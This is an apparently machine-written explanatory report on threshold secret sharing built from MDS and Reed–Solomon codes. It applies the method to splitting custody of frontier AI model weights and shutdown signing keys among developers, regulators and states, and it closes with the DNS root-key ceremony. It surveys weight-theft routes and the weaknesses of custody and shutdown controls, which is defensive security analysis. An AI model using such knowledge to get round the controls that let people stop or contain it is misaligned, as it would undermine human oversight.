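# Threshold secret sharing from MDS codes for splitting custody of frontier model weights and shutdown keys

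## What is to be split, and among whom

A k-of-n threshold secret sharing scheme divides a secret among n custodians by giving each one a piece of data, called a share. Any k custodians can combine their shares to recover the whole secret. Any k − 1 custodians who pool their shares learn nothing about it, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy, and it relies on a theorem about maximum distance separable (MDS) codes, a family of error-correcting codes.

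Organisations have guarded cryptographic keys this way for decades. A newer idea is to apply the method to the most capable AI models. A company, its regulator and perhaps other governments would each hold a share of either the model's weights or a key that can stop it from running, so that none of them could act alone. However, the theorem applies to shares that stay in storage, and a model is useful only while it runs.

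### The weights, and why a copy is enough

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, which are hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model makes few errors. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that each weight sets how much influence one piece of data has on the next step of a calculation.

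OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their weight files, but several Chinese developers offer theirs for download. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) lists four of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up 167 gigabytes, GLM-5.3 takes up 756, DeepSeek V4 Pro 893, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, about 1,560. File size is not proportional to the number of weights because developers round the weights to different degrees. GLM-5.3 uses about one byte per weight, and the other three use a little over half a byte. Moonshot AI conceded on its launch page, *Kimi K3*, that the model trailed the strongest closed ones, so the files that most need guarding may well be larger. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is a fair round figure for a frontier model, and this report uses it as the standard example.

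A thief who copies such a file gets nearly everything needed to run the model, without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The thief then needs only computing power and the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had leaked irreversibly.

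The size of the file does offer some protection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if a data centre lets out only 10 gigabytes, an attacker can take no more than that by this route. That is one per cent of the standard example. The paper adds that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a defender can set the limit low and still deliver answers to customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them an extremely useful barrier that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to those users.

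### The push for stronger custody

Most of the field's vocabulary for weight theft comes from RAND's report. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many of these vectors have little to do with conventional hacking, such as bribery, extortion, a spy who applies for a job, a vendor with access to information, or an armed break-in. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have any access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens.

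The report then sets out five security levels, each defined by the attacker whom a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

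Multiparty authorisation, which requires more than one person to agree to a sensitive action, first appears in the SL3 benchmark. If a company enforces this rule in software, an administrator who controls the software can get round it. Secret sharing enforces the rule mathematically, at least until the custodians combine their shares. It is harder to reconcile with SL5, whose benchmark calls for an irrecoverable key policy, with no alternative way to retrieve a key. A k-of-n scheme designed to survive lost shares looks much like a retrieval system, so its designers would have to show that a quorum of at least k custodians acting together is the only way to obtain the key.

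RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, but others have since adopted it as a goal. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip providers and data-centre operators, are working on a technical standard for it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed an American national sprint to reach it. A later RAND report extends the method from weights to the algorithmic insights behind them and lists 44 attack vectors against those insights.

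On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Illinois as the third state with such a law, after California and New York, and the first of the three to require an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

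The phrase about internal parties matters for custody because ordinary encryption restrains a company's own staff and executives least. But the act leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer and does not require shared control. Its duty to report incidents is also narrow, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

### Three different secrets

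Talk of "splitting the model" can refer to any of three secrets, and a scheme that suits one may do little for another.

The weights are the largest item to be split. Custodians could in principle hold shares of the whole terabyte file. A developer can also encrypt the file with a short key, typically 256 bits long, store the encrypted file anywhere convenient, and split only the key among the custodians. Large systems often use one key to encrypt the file and another to encrypt that key; the term "wrapping key" covers both.

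A wrapping key is 32 bytes long, short enough to copy onto a slip of paper, so a cap on outgoing data cannot prevent its theft. The key is useless to a thief without the encrypted file, but anyone who has both can decrypt the weights. Changing the key afterwards does not help if the thief kept the old encrypted copy.

The signing key, by contrast, authenticates orders and does not decrypt anything. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a private key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Chips or data centres could store the public key and carry out only orders with a valid signature. Someone who steals the signing key can forge orders, which is serious, but unlike with stolen weights, the owners can replace the key, provided the machines can accept a new public key.

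Signed orders can control a model in two ways. In the first, the machines run until they receive a signed stop order, the situation for which legislators have drafted emergency shutdown bills. Custodians who withhold their signatures then keep the model running, and if the key is lost, nobody can halt it any more. In the second, the machines need a fresh signed permission every week or month, so custodians can switch the model off by withholding their signatures, and it also halts if the key is lost.

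### Who might hold the shares

A 3-of-5 scheme could have the developer, a cloud operator, a regulator, an auditor and a foreign state as custodians. There is some reason to include each of them, though the others also have some reason to distrust it.

The developer made the model and had all of it before anyone computed a share. The other custodians fear that it will unilaterally run the model or train it further after promising not to. The cloud operator owns the machines and employs the people with physical access to them, so the natural worry is theft. An auditor has less at stake in the model and probably a smaller security budget, so its share is a likely one to be lost or obtained by an outsider. The Illinois act forbids an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, though the developer still pays the auditor's fee. Auditors under the act check compliance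 and hold no keys, but a company that chose one as a custodian would face the same independence problem.

A regulator might refuse to take part for political reasons or because a court ordered it to. It can also pressure the other custodians within its borders. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. A foreign state is an attractive custodian because the home government cannot simply order it to hand over its share. But it is also the custodian most likely to refuse out of rivalry, and states are at the top of RAND's scale of attackers.

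The choice of k and n trades these dangers against one another. In the 3-of-5 scheme, any two custodians can lose their shares or refuse, and the remaining three can still recover the secret. Any three can also collude. Raising the threshold to four stops three custodians from colluding, but then two refusals are enough to block recovery. A higher k therefore protects better against theft and unilateral use but worse against loss and refusal. The theorem treats the five shares as separate obstacles, but a government that can compel the developer, the cloud operator and the auditor already has a quorum in the 3-of-5 scheme.

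### A secret in constant use

To serve a model, meaning to answer users' requests with it, the operator copies the weights from storage into the memory of a group of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and leaves them there for as long as the service runs. A frontier model usually needs many GPUs. Yuan and colleagues spread each of their four models evenly over 32, which puts 48.75 gigabytes of Kimi K3 on each GPU. The one-terabyte example would put 31.25 gigabytes on each GPU, plus working memory for the conversations.

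All four of those models are mixtures of experts. A layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 for each token. Engineers can cut individual blocks of weights into pieces or give each GPU a set of complete experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) puts 112 experts on each GPU in a group of 8, or 28 on each in a group of 32.

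The model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the GPUs go through all the layers in order, read the weights they need from memory, multiply them by the numbers that represent the text so far, and send one another the results. A single token uses fewer than 2 per cent of Kimi K3's experts in any layer, but a busy service handles many requests together, and different requests use different experts. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) estimates that 14 to 131 simultaneous requests make each step read 27 to 97 per cent of the experts, assuming that the router spreads its choices evenly. The estimate comes from a test of models too big for the memory of the GPU that ran them. Part of the weights had to come from a neighbouring processor's memory at roughly 180 to 330 gigabytes a second, and even at that speed the service slowed down badly,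 so there is no time for a custodian to approve each read.

Spreading weights over 32 GPUs gives no secrecy, because each GPU holds a readable thirty-second of the file. Someone who copies one GPU's memory gets that fraction of the weights, whereas a custodian with one share of a 3-of-5 secret-sharing scheme learns nothing about them. The GPUs are also normally in one data centre under one operator, who can read all of them.

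A quorum can reconstruct a key kept in a safe, use it for an hour in front of witnesses, and destroy the assembled copy. The key exists only as shares for the rest of the year, so the theorem that fewer than k shares reveal nothing describes the real situation almost all the time. The weights of a model in service, by contrast, may exist whole and readable for months. The operator needs the custodians only once, to release the weights or their key. Someone with only k − 1 shares still learns nothing from them, but the operator, who may own just one share, now has the entire model on its servers. It is therefore unclear whether the guarantee still means anything while the secret is in use.

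Researchers call joint control of AI models "shared model governance". Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind used the term early on, in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines it as distributing control over training or inference (the running of a trained model) so that neither can proceed unless all parties agree. This definition covers how the model is used, whereas secret sharing by itself covers only how it is stored. Requiring everyone to agree is also stricter than setting a threshold k below n, since one lost share or one custodian's refusal stops the model.

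The same survey describes several technical routes. Each party can hold a different part of the weights, which it can read, so that no one has the full set. The parties can use multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption, which let computers work on data that stays shared or encrypted, but Martic and colleagues judged in 2018 that both were far too slow for training large networks. Or they can run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's operator. The weights are whole and readable inside the chip, so the custodians have to trust its manufacturer.

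## How the Singleton bound and Reed–Solomon codes give k-of-n sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about locks. Eleven scientists want to keep their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. For each group of five, there must be at least one lock that none of them can open. Two different groups of five cannot have the same such lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 ways to choose five people out of eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys, one for each group of five that excludes them. Shamir's scheme gives each scientist one number instead.

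The extreme cases, k = 1 and k = n, are easy. *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) describes an owner who backs up a key in n safe deposit boxes. If every box holds a full copy, the key survives as long as one box does, but a thief needs only one box. If the owner instead fills n − 1 boxes with random numbers and puts the key plus the sum of those numbers in the last, a thief needs all n boxes, but losing any one of them destroys the key. Karnin and colleagues call this danger the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats punch cards.

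These are 1-of-n and n-of-n schemes. A scheme between these extremes needs enough redundancy to make up for missing shares, but k − 1 custodians must learn nothing about the secret. The theory of error-correcting codes describes exactly how much redundancy meets both requirements.

### Codes and the Singleton bound

A code is a set of strings, called codewords, that all have the same length N and use symbols from an alphabet of size q. The distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. The code's minimum distance, d, is the smallest distance between any two distinct codewords.

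If a code has minimum distance d, a receiver can recover up to d − 1 missing symbols in a codeword, provided it knows which positions are blank. Every other codeword differs from the original in at least d positions, so it conflicts with at least one surviving symbol. Only the original matches all the surviving symbols, so the receiver can identify it and fill in the blanks.

But the farther apart codewords must be, the fewer a code can have. The Singleton bound states that a code of length N and minimum distance d has at most q^(N−d+1) codewords. To prove it, we delete the first d − 1 symbols of every codeword. Any two codewords differed in at least d positions, so they still differ in at least one, and the shortened strings are all distinct. Each has N − d + 1 symbols, and only q^(N−d+1) strings of that length exist. The bound is named after Richard Singleton, who published it in 1964,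 although D. D. Joshi had proved it in 1958 and Yasuo Komamiya even earlier.

Most codes used in practice are linear. Their symbols are elements of a finite field, and adding two codewords or multiplying one by a constant always gives another codeword. A linear code of dimension k has exactly q^k codewords, so the sender can choose k symbols freely and the other N − k are redundancy. The Singleton bound then becomes d ≤ N − k + 1, and a code is maximum distance separable (MDS) if d = N − k + 1. Some authors reserve the name for linear codes, but the arguments that follow depend only on the number of codewords and the distance between them.

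In an MDS code, any k symbols of a codeword determine all the rest. Two codewords that agreed in k positions could differ in at most N − k, which is one less than the minimum distance, so they must be the same codeword. Those k symbols can also take any values. The q^k codewords all have different entries in the chosen k positions, and there are only q^k possible combinations of entries, so each combination occurs exactly once. Any code with minimum distance d can recover d − 1 missing symbols, but *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026) points out that MDS codes are the ones in which every choice of values for the remaining positions belongs to exactly one codeword.

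Both safe deposit box schemes give MDS codes over any alphabet, even one with only the symbols 0 and 1. Full copies form a code with k = 1 and d = N. The boxes of random numbers and their sum, together with the key itself, form a code with k = N − 1 and d = 2. For thresholds in between, the construction needs an alphabet with more than two symbols and arithmetic on it.

### Reed–Solomon codes

The simplest finite fields use arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 17, the sum of 9 and 12 is 4, and 3 times 6 is 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero has an inverse like this, so you can divide by it. Other finite fields have a size that is a power of a prime, such as GF(256), which software often uses and which has one element for each possible byte.

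In 1960 Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon, then at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, described a code built from polynomials over a finite field. Choose N different elements of the field as evaluation points. For every polynomial

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

the codeword is the list of its values at the N points. Each of the k coefficients can be any of the q field elements, which makes q^k polynomials of degree below k.

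To find the minimum distance, take two different polynomials f and g of this kind. Their codewords agree only where f − g is zero. The polynomial f − g is nonzero and has degree at most k − 1. Dividing out a factor x − r for each root r lowers the degree by one, so f − g has at most k − 1 roots. The two codewords therefore agree in at most k − 1 positions and differ in at least N − k + 1. The Singleton bound rules out a larger minimum distance, so d is exactly N − k + 1 and the code is MDS.

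Hard drives, memory controllers and compact discs use Reed–Solomon codes to repair damaged data, and the Voyager probes used them to send pictures back to Earth. None of these uses involves secrecy. To share a secret, the dealer picks a codeword at random from those that contain the secret in a chosen position, then hands out all the other symbols as shares.

### Shamir's scheme and why it works

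For n custodians, the dealer uses a Reed–Solomon code of length n + 1 with evaluation points 0, 1, 2, …, n. The symbol at x = 0 is the secret s, and nobody receives it. Since f(0) = a₀, the dealer sets a₀ = s, draws the other k − 1 coefficients independently and uniformly from the whole field, and gives custodian i the value f(i). The field and the evaluation points are public. Each custodian must store i along with the share.

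Recovery follows at once from the MDS property. A quorum of k custodians has k symbols of the codeword, which determine all the others, including the one at zero. In practice the quorum uses Lagrange's interpolation formula. It multiplies each share by a known constant and adds up the results:

s = the sum of λᵢ f(i) over the k custodians taking part, where λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over the other k − 1 custodians j.

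The multipliers λᵢ depend only on who takes part, so anyone can work them out in advance.

For secrecy, suppose that k − 1 custodians pool their shares. These shares and any one of the q possible secrets together make k symbols, and exactly one codeword contains them all. For any given secret, the dealer picks one of q^(k−1) polynomials with equal probability, and exactly one of those produces the custodians' shares. The custodians would therefore see these shares with the same probability, 1/q^(k−1), under every possible secret, so the shares are no evidence for one secret over another. A smaller group also learns nothing about the secret, since it sees only some of these shares.

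Shamir says that all values of the secret are equally likely given k − 1 shares, which is true if they were equally likely before. Karnin and colleagues use the more general condition that k − 1 shares leave the uncertainty about the secret unchanged. A thief who already knew that a key began with eight zeros would learn nothing more about it from k − 1 shares.

The argument holds however much computing power an attacker has. An attacker who tried every polynomial would find all q possible secrets and have no reason to prefer one. Ordinary encryption gives a much weaker guarantee, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key and recognise the right one.

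Both proofs use only the fact that any k symbols of an MDS codeword can be chosen freely and together determine the rest. Neither proof relies on polynomials, so the scheme works with any MDS code, and any position in the codeword can hold the secret.

### A 3-of-5 scheme modulo 17

Suppose the secret is 5 and the dealer draws the random coefficients 4 and 2. The polynomial is f(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x², with all arithmetic modulo 17.

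| Custodian | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 + 8 + 8 = 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 + 12 + 18 = 35 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 + 16 + 32 = 53 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 + 20 + 50 = 75 | 7 |

Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 4 meet. The multiplier for custodian 1 is 2/(2 − 1) × 4/(4 − 1) = 8/3. Modulo 17, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 6, so this is 48, or 14. Custodian 2's multiplier is 1/(1 − 2) × 4/(4 − 2) = −2, or 15, and custodian 4's is 1/(1 − 4) × 2/(2 − 4) = 1/3, or 6. Multiplying each share by its multiplier and adding the results gives 14 × 11 + 15 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 226, which is 5 modulo 17, so the secret is 5.

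Now suppose that only custodians 1 and 2 meet, with the shares 11 and 4. For any supposed secret s, they need coefficients a and b such that s + a + b = 11 and s + 2a + 4b = 4. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives 2b = s − 1, so b = 9(s − 1), because 9 is the inverse of 2 modulo 17. It follows that a = 3 + 7s. There is exactly one solution for each of the 17 values of s. Five of them are:

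| Supposed secret | Polynomial that fits shares 11 and 4 | Custodian 3's share in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x + 8x² | 13 |
| 1 | 1 + 10x | 14 |
| 5 | 5 + 4x + 2x² | 1 |
| 12 | 12 + 2x + 14x² | 8 |
| 16 | 16 + 13x + 16x² | 12 |

The right-hand column is always the supposed secret plus 13, or equivalently minus 4. Custodians 1 and 2 can work out from their pooled shares that the secret is custodian 3's share plus 4, but this does not help them, because that share could be any of the 17 numbers.

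The polynomial for a secret of 1 is a straight line, with no x² term. If the software rejected a leading coefficient of zero, on the mistaken assumption that a 3-of-5 scheme needs a true quadratic, custodians 1 and 2 could rule out 1 as the secret. The leak would be larger if the scheme used ordinary whole numbers instead of arithmetic modulo 17. Custodian 2's share would then be f(2) = s + 2a + 4b = 21. Since 2a + 4b is even, custodian 2 could tell from this share alone that s is odd, which reveals one bit of the secret.

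The dealer can also change the shares without changing the secret. The dealer picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, say 3x + x², and evaluates it at each custodian's point. Each custodian adds the result to the old share. The new shares are 15, 14, 2, 13 and 13, and they lie on 5 + 7x + 3x². A thief who stole custodian 1's share before the change and the shares of custodians 2 and 4 after it would compute 14 × 11 + 15 × 14 + 6 × 13 = 442, which is 0 modulo 17, not the secret. Shamir recommended changing the shares frequently, since shares stolen before and after a change do not combine. This protects the secret only if the custodians erase their old shares, because any three of those still give 5.

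### The size of a blocking set

The n shares without the secret also form an MDS code. Removing one symbol from every codeword lowers the distance by at most one, from n − k + 2 to n − k + 1, which is the largest distance the Singleton bound allows for a code of length n with q^k codewords. The custodians can therefore recover the secret even if any n − k shares are missing. If n − k + 1 shares are missing, the remaining k − 1 reveal nothing about the secret, by the secrecy proof. A blocking set is a group whose refusal or loss prevents recovery, so the smallest blocking sets are exactly the groups of n − k + 1 custodians.

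| Threshold, with five custodians | Largest group that learns nothing | Smallest blocking set |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 1 |

The sizes of the smallest quorum and the smallest blocking set always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, raising k by one shrinks the smallest blocking set by one. Making both larger requires more custodians. For example, if reconstructing the secret should take at least five custodians and blocking reconstruction should also take at least five, the scheme needs nine.

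Shamir suggested n = 2k − 1, which includes 3-of-5 and 5-of-9. The quorum and the blocking set both contain k shares. The key survives the destruction of k − 1 shares, and an attacker who gets k − 1 of the remaining k still cannot reconstruct it. Shamir saw the blocking power as an advantage for groups whose members distrust one another, because a large enough majority can take an action and a large enough minority can block it. He noted that giving every member a veto could paralyse the group.

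The formula counts shares, not people, and one person can hold several. One of Shamir's examples sets a threshold of three shares for signing cheques and gives a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone. Holding more shares makes it easier both to recover the secret and to block its recovery. An AI developer with two of the five shares in a 3-of-5 scheme could do either to the model weights with the help of any one other party. Later cryptographers extended secret sharing to any rule under which a group that can recover the secret never loses that ability by gaining members. A company could therefore require its regulator's share for every recovery, but the regulator could then block recovery alone.

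### Why a share cannot be shorter than the secret

In the example, the secret and each share are numbers from 0 to 16, so each share is the same size as the secret. No scheme with perfect secrecy can have shares smaller than the secret, even when the secret is a terabyte of weights.

If k − 1 custodians pool their shares, perfect secrecy means that every secret is still possible. Adding one more custodian's share determines the secret, so different secrets must correspond to different values of that last share. The last share therefore has at least as many possible values as the secret. The same bound applies to every share, because any custodian can be the last to join.

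Karnin and colleagues prove a version of this for secrets whose values are not equally likely. Each share must have at least as much uncertainty, measured in bits, as the secret. An owner can therefore save space by compressing a file before splitting it, but weights compress poorly. Five custodians of the one-terabyte example would have to store about five terabytes in total, whereas each share of a 32-byte wrapping key takes up only 32 bytes. Schemes with smaller shares exist, but they give up perfect secrecy.

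Shamir's shares are exactly as large as the secret, so they meet this bound. Cryptographers call a perfect scheme with this property ideal. To share a longer secret, such as a 32-byte key, the dealer can split it into single bytes and share each one over GF(256) with fresh random coefficients. A 3-of-5 scheme uses two random bytes for each byte of the secret, or 64 for the whole key.

### Other schemes, and the road back to codes

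George Blakley published a different solution in June 1979, five months before Shamir's paper appeared. For a threshold of three, his secret is a point in three-dimensional space, and each custodian gets a plane that passes through it. Three planes normally meet only at that point, but two meet in a line, so two custodians know only that the point is somewhere on that line. If the secret is a single coordinate of the point, every value of that coordinate normally remains possible. Each plane takes three numbers to describe, while Shamir's share is one number, and Shamir called the scheme somewhat less efficient than his own. Blakley chose the planes at random, so his argument for secrecy was probabilistic. Karnin and colleagues removed the chance by choosing the geometry in advance from a suitable code, and they showed that Shamir's polynomials are a special case of their method.

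Shamir did not mention codes. Robert McEliece and Dilip Sarwate noticed the connection in *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* (1981) and pointed out that existing decoding algorithms extend Shamir's method, for example to cases where some custodians submit false shares.

Conversely, every ideal threshold scheme is an MDS code. In such a scheme, the secret and each share have the same number of possible values, b. When k − 1 shares are fixed, all b secrets remain possible, and each requires a different value of any further share. That share has only b values, so they match the secrets one to one. The secret and any k − 1 shares therefore determine every other share. Any k shares do so too, because they determine the secret. The possible lists of the secret followed by the n shares form a code of length n + 1. Two different lists can agree in at most k − 1 places, so they differ in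 at least n − k + 2. Changing one share at a time shows that any k shares take every combination of values, so there are b^k lists. A code of length n + 1 with b^k codewords and a distance of n − k + 2 meets the Singleton bound.

Karnin and colleagues published most of this result in 1983. Pieprzyk and Zhang (2004), in *Characterisations of Ideal Threshold Schemes*, proved the full equivalence under weaker conditions than earlier work had required. They required only that k − 1 shares never rule out any secret. That condition alone would allow some secrets to be much more likely than others. But if the shares are no larger than the secret, the one-to-one matching makes all secrets fit those shares equally often, so the scheme is perfect.

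The equivalence means that if a vendor's custody scheme offers perfect secrecy, a k-of-n threshold and shares no longer than the secret, it uses an MDS code, even if the vendor calls it something else.

Because of the equivalence, limits on code length also limit the number of custodians. Shamir's version needs n + 1 different evaluation points, so n is at most q − 1, which allows 16 custodians modulo 17 and 255 with bytes. Karnin and colleagues added one more custodian by using the polynomial's leading coefficient as an extra share. They also proved that no scheme of this kind, linear or not, can have more than q + k − 2 custodians when k is smaller than q.

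Coding theorists conjectured that a linear MDS code over a field of q elements has length at most q + 1, apart from trivial codes and, when q is even, codes of length q + 2 with k = 3 or k = q − 1. *On the MDS conjecture in even characteristic* (2026) proves this for every field whose size is a power of two. The secret takes up one position, so a linear scheme on bytes can serve at most 256 custodians, or 257 at thresholds of 3 and 255. The trivial 1-of-n and n-of-n schemes have no such limit. Simeon Ball had already proved the conjecture for fields of prime size. It remains open in general for fields whose size is a higher power of an odd prime, although *A linear-in-$q$ range of dimensions for the MDS conjecture* (2026) extends the range of known cases and completes the proof for the field of 49 elements.

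A company with five custodians can always satisfy these limits by choosing a larger field. Shamir noted that 16-bit arithmetic is enough for 64,000 shares. But the limits do prevent a designer from working on very small pieces of the secret. Pieprzyk and Zhang's bounds require an ideal 3-of-5 scheme to use an alphabet of at least four symbols, so it cannot split a file one bit at a time into one-bit shares.

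### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes an honest dealer. The dealer knows the secret and every share, and the scheme cannot prevent the dealer from keeping them. For a frontier model, the natural dealer is the developer, who can keep a copy of the weights. A dealer can also hand out inconsistent shares. Suppose custodian 3 gets 9 instead of 1. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 would then recover 13, while custodians 1, 2 and 4 would recover 5. Neither group would notice anything wrong, because any three shares fit some polynomial. Karnin and colleagues proved that no ideal scheme can detect tampering when exactly k custodians take part. They suggested publishing a one-way function of the secret, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so that the custodians can check their result. This replaces perfect secrecy with computational security, because an attacker with unlimited computing power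 could work backwards from the published value.

The coefficients must be truly random. If custodian 1 can guess that the dealer drew 4 and 2, they can recover the secret from their share alone, since 11 − 4 − 2 = 5. Most computers use an algorithm to stretch a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. This gives the dealer only computational security, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed. Reusing coefficients also leaks information. If the dealer shares the secrets 5 and 9 with the same 4 and 2, custodian 1 receives 11 and 15 and learns that the secrets differ by 4. To avoid reusing coefficients when sharing a terabyte file byte by byte, a 3-of-5 dealer would need two terabytes of fresh random numbers.

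The theorem also assumes that the attacker has k − 1 complete shares and no information about the others. In the example, someone who knows shares 1 and 2 and learns that share 3 is odd can cut the list of possible secrets from 17 to 8. The proof also does not apply to an attacker who has a few bits of every share but no complete share. *Quantum Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026) studies this kind of leakage, which could come from the hardware that stores the shares.

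Finally, the theorem does not cover what happens after reconstruction. In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques with a device that accepts any three executives' magnetic cards, assembles a temporary copy of the signing key and later destroys it. Shamir remarked that the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret information, but this is true only when the device is idle. During signing it holds the whole key, and the executives have to trust that it signs only that cheque and keeps no copy.

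## The internet's root signing key: three of seven to use it, five of seven to recover it

The root key of the domain name system (DNS) is one of the longest-running public examples of shared key custody, and the arrangement works much like Shamir's cheque-signing company. DNS turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of machines, and the root key lets other computers check that the answers are genuine. The root key signs a short list of keys, one of which signs the root zone, the directory of top-level domains such as .org and .jp.

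Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the root key and publishes its rules under the name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. Verisign, an American company, holds a separate key that signs the root zone.

### Two thresholds for two jobs

The root key signing key (KSK) is stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven volunteer Crypto Officers must take part to activate an HSM. Five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders, also volunteers, can rebuild the separate key that encrypts the KSK's backups. The volunteers must come from separate organisations, and none may have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

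| | Crypto Officers | Recovery Key Share Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Seven at each of two sites | Seven in all |
| What each one keeps | A metal key to a safe deposit box | A smartcard with one share |
| When they are needed | One or two ceremonies a year | After a disaster |
| Smallest quorum | Three at one site | Five |
| Smallest blocking set | Five at one site | Three |

Only the five-of-seven recovery scheme is secret sharing in Shamir's sense. An HSM generates the backup key and exports it as seven shares, and the policy forbids any person or organisation from holding the whole key. The encrypted backups stay in safes at the two sites, and anyone who stole one would still need five of the seven shares to decrypt it.

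The root key itself is never split into shares. Unlike Shamir's cheque-signing device, the HSMs hold the whole key even when idle, so they must resist tampering at all times. The root key also can't have perfect secrecy, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could compute it from the public key. The same is true of any signing key, including one used to shut down an AI model.

Two thresholds let PTI partly avoid the trade-off between theft and refusal. Ceremonies take place several times a year and people fall ill or miss flights, so a low threshold for using the key is convenient. A ceremony can go ahead with four of a site's seven officers absent, and PTI can also move it to the other site. Recovery should almost never happen, so PTI can set a higher threshold for it, although three missing share holders are then enough to prevent it.

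In 2008, the US government considered a design, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each have held a share of the root key itself. In the design that ICANN adopted, a single operator has the whole key and outsiders control access to it.

Those outsiders live in many countries. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers, only one of them American, and seven share holders: two from the United States and one each from New Zealand, Czechia, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. But both sites are in the United States, so an American court could order the seizure of every HSM without asking any of them. A foreign state that held a share in an AI model would have the same worry about the country hosting the machines.

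### A ceremony in Virginia

PTI usually holds four ceremonies a year, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* documents the one in Culpeper on 30 April 2026. The day before, staff serviced the two safes and filmed the work. The ceremony was scheduled for four and a half hours, with the following day in reserve.

Each officer brings a metal key to the site and opens a safe deposit box containing a smartcard. Staff fetch the HSM from another safe. They start the signing computer from an operating system that IANA publishes with its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so outsiders can check that their copy matches. Three officers then insert their cards into the HSM one at a time to activate it.

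Verisign has meanwhile sent the public keys it wants to use next quarter. The participants check a hash of this request to confirm that it is authentic, and the HSM signs the keys. The policy does not allow the root key to sign anything else, except a proof that the operator possesses it. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so the ceremony produces enough of them to cover the quarter. The officers must stay until staff deactivate the HSM. PTI sends the signatures to Verisign, and the cards go back into their boxes.

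Signing took up little of the afternoon, according to the time stamps on the April logs. The software ran three times, and the last run began less than eleven minutes after the first. Two of the runs produced spare signatures that would let the operators back out of a key change planned for October. IANA broadcasts each ceremony live and later posts the logs, the annotated script and the footage from three cameras.

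### The published PIN

Every officer's smartcard has the same PIN, "11223344", set in a policy that anyone can download. The cards stay at the sites in locked boxes, and each officer takes home only a metal key that is useless away from the site. The security comes from the building, the safes and the witnesses, so a secret PIN would mainly add the risk that an officer forgot it.

The three-of-seven rule also depends on people following it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) describes what happens if signatures are about to expire and the officers cannot come. The officers can send their metal keys to PTI by courier. If there is no time for that, staff film themselves drilling open the boxes. The staff then have the cards and the PIN, so they can sign without any officer present.

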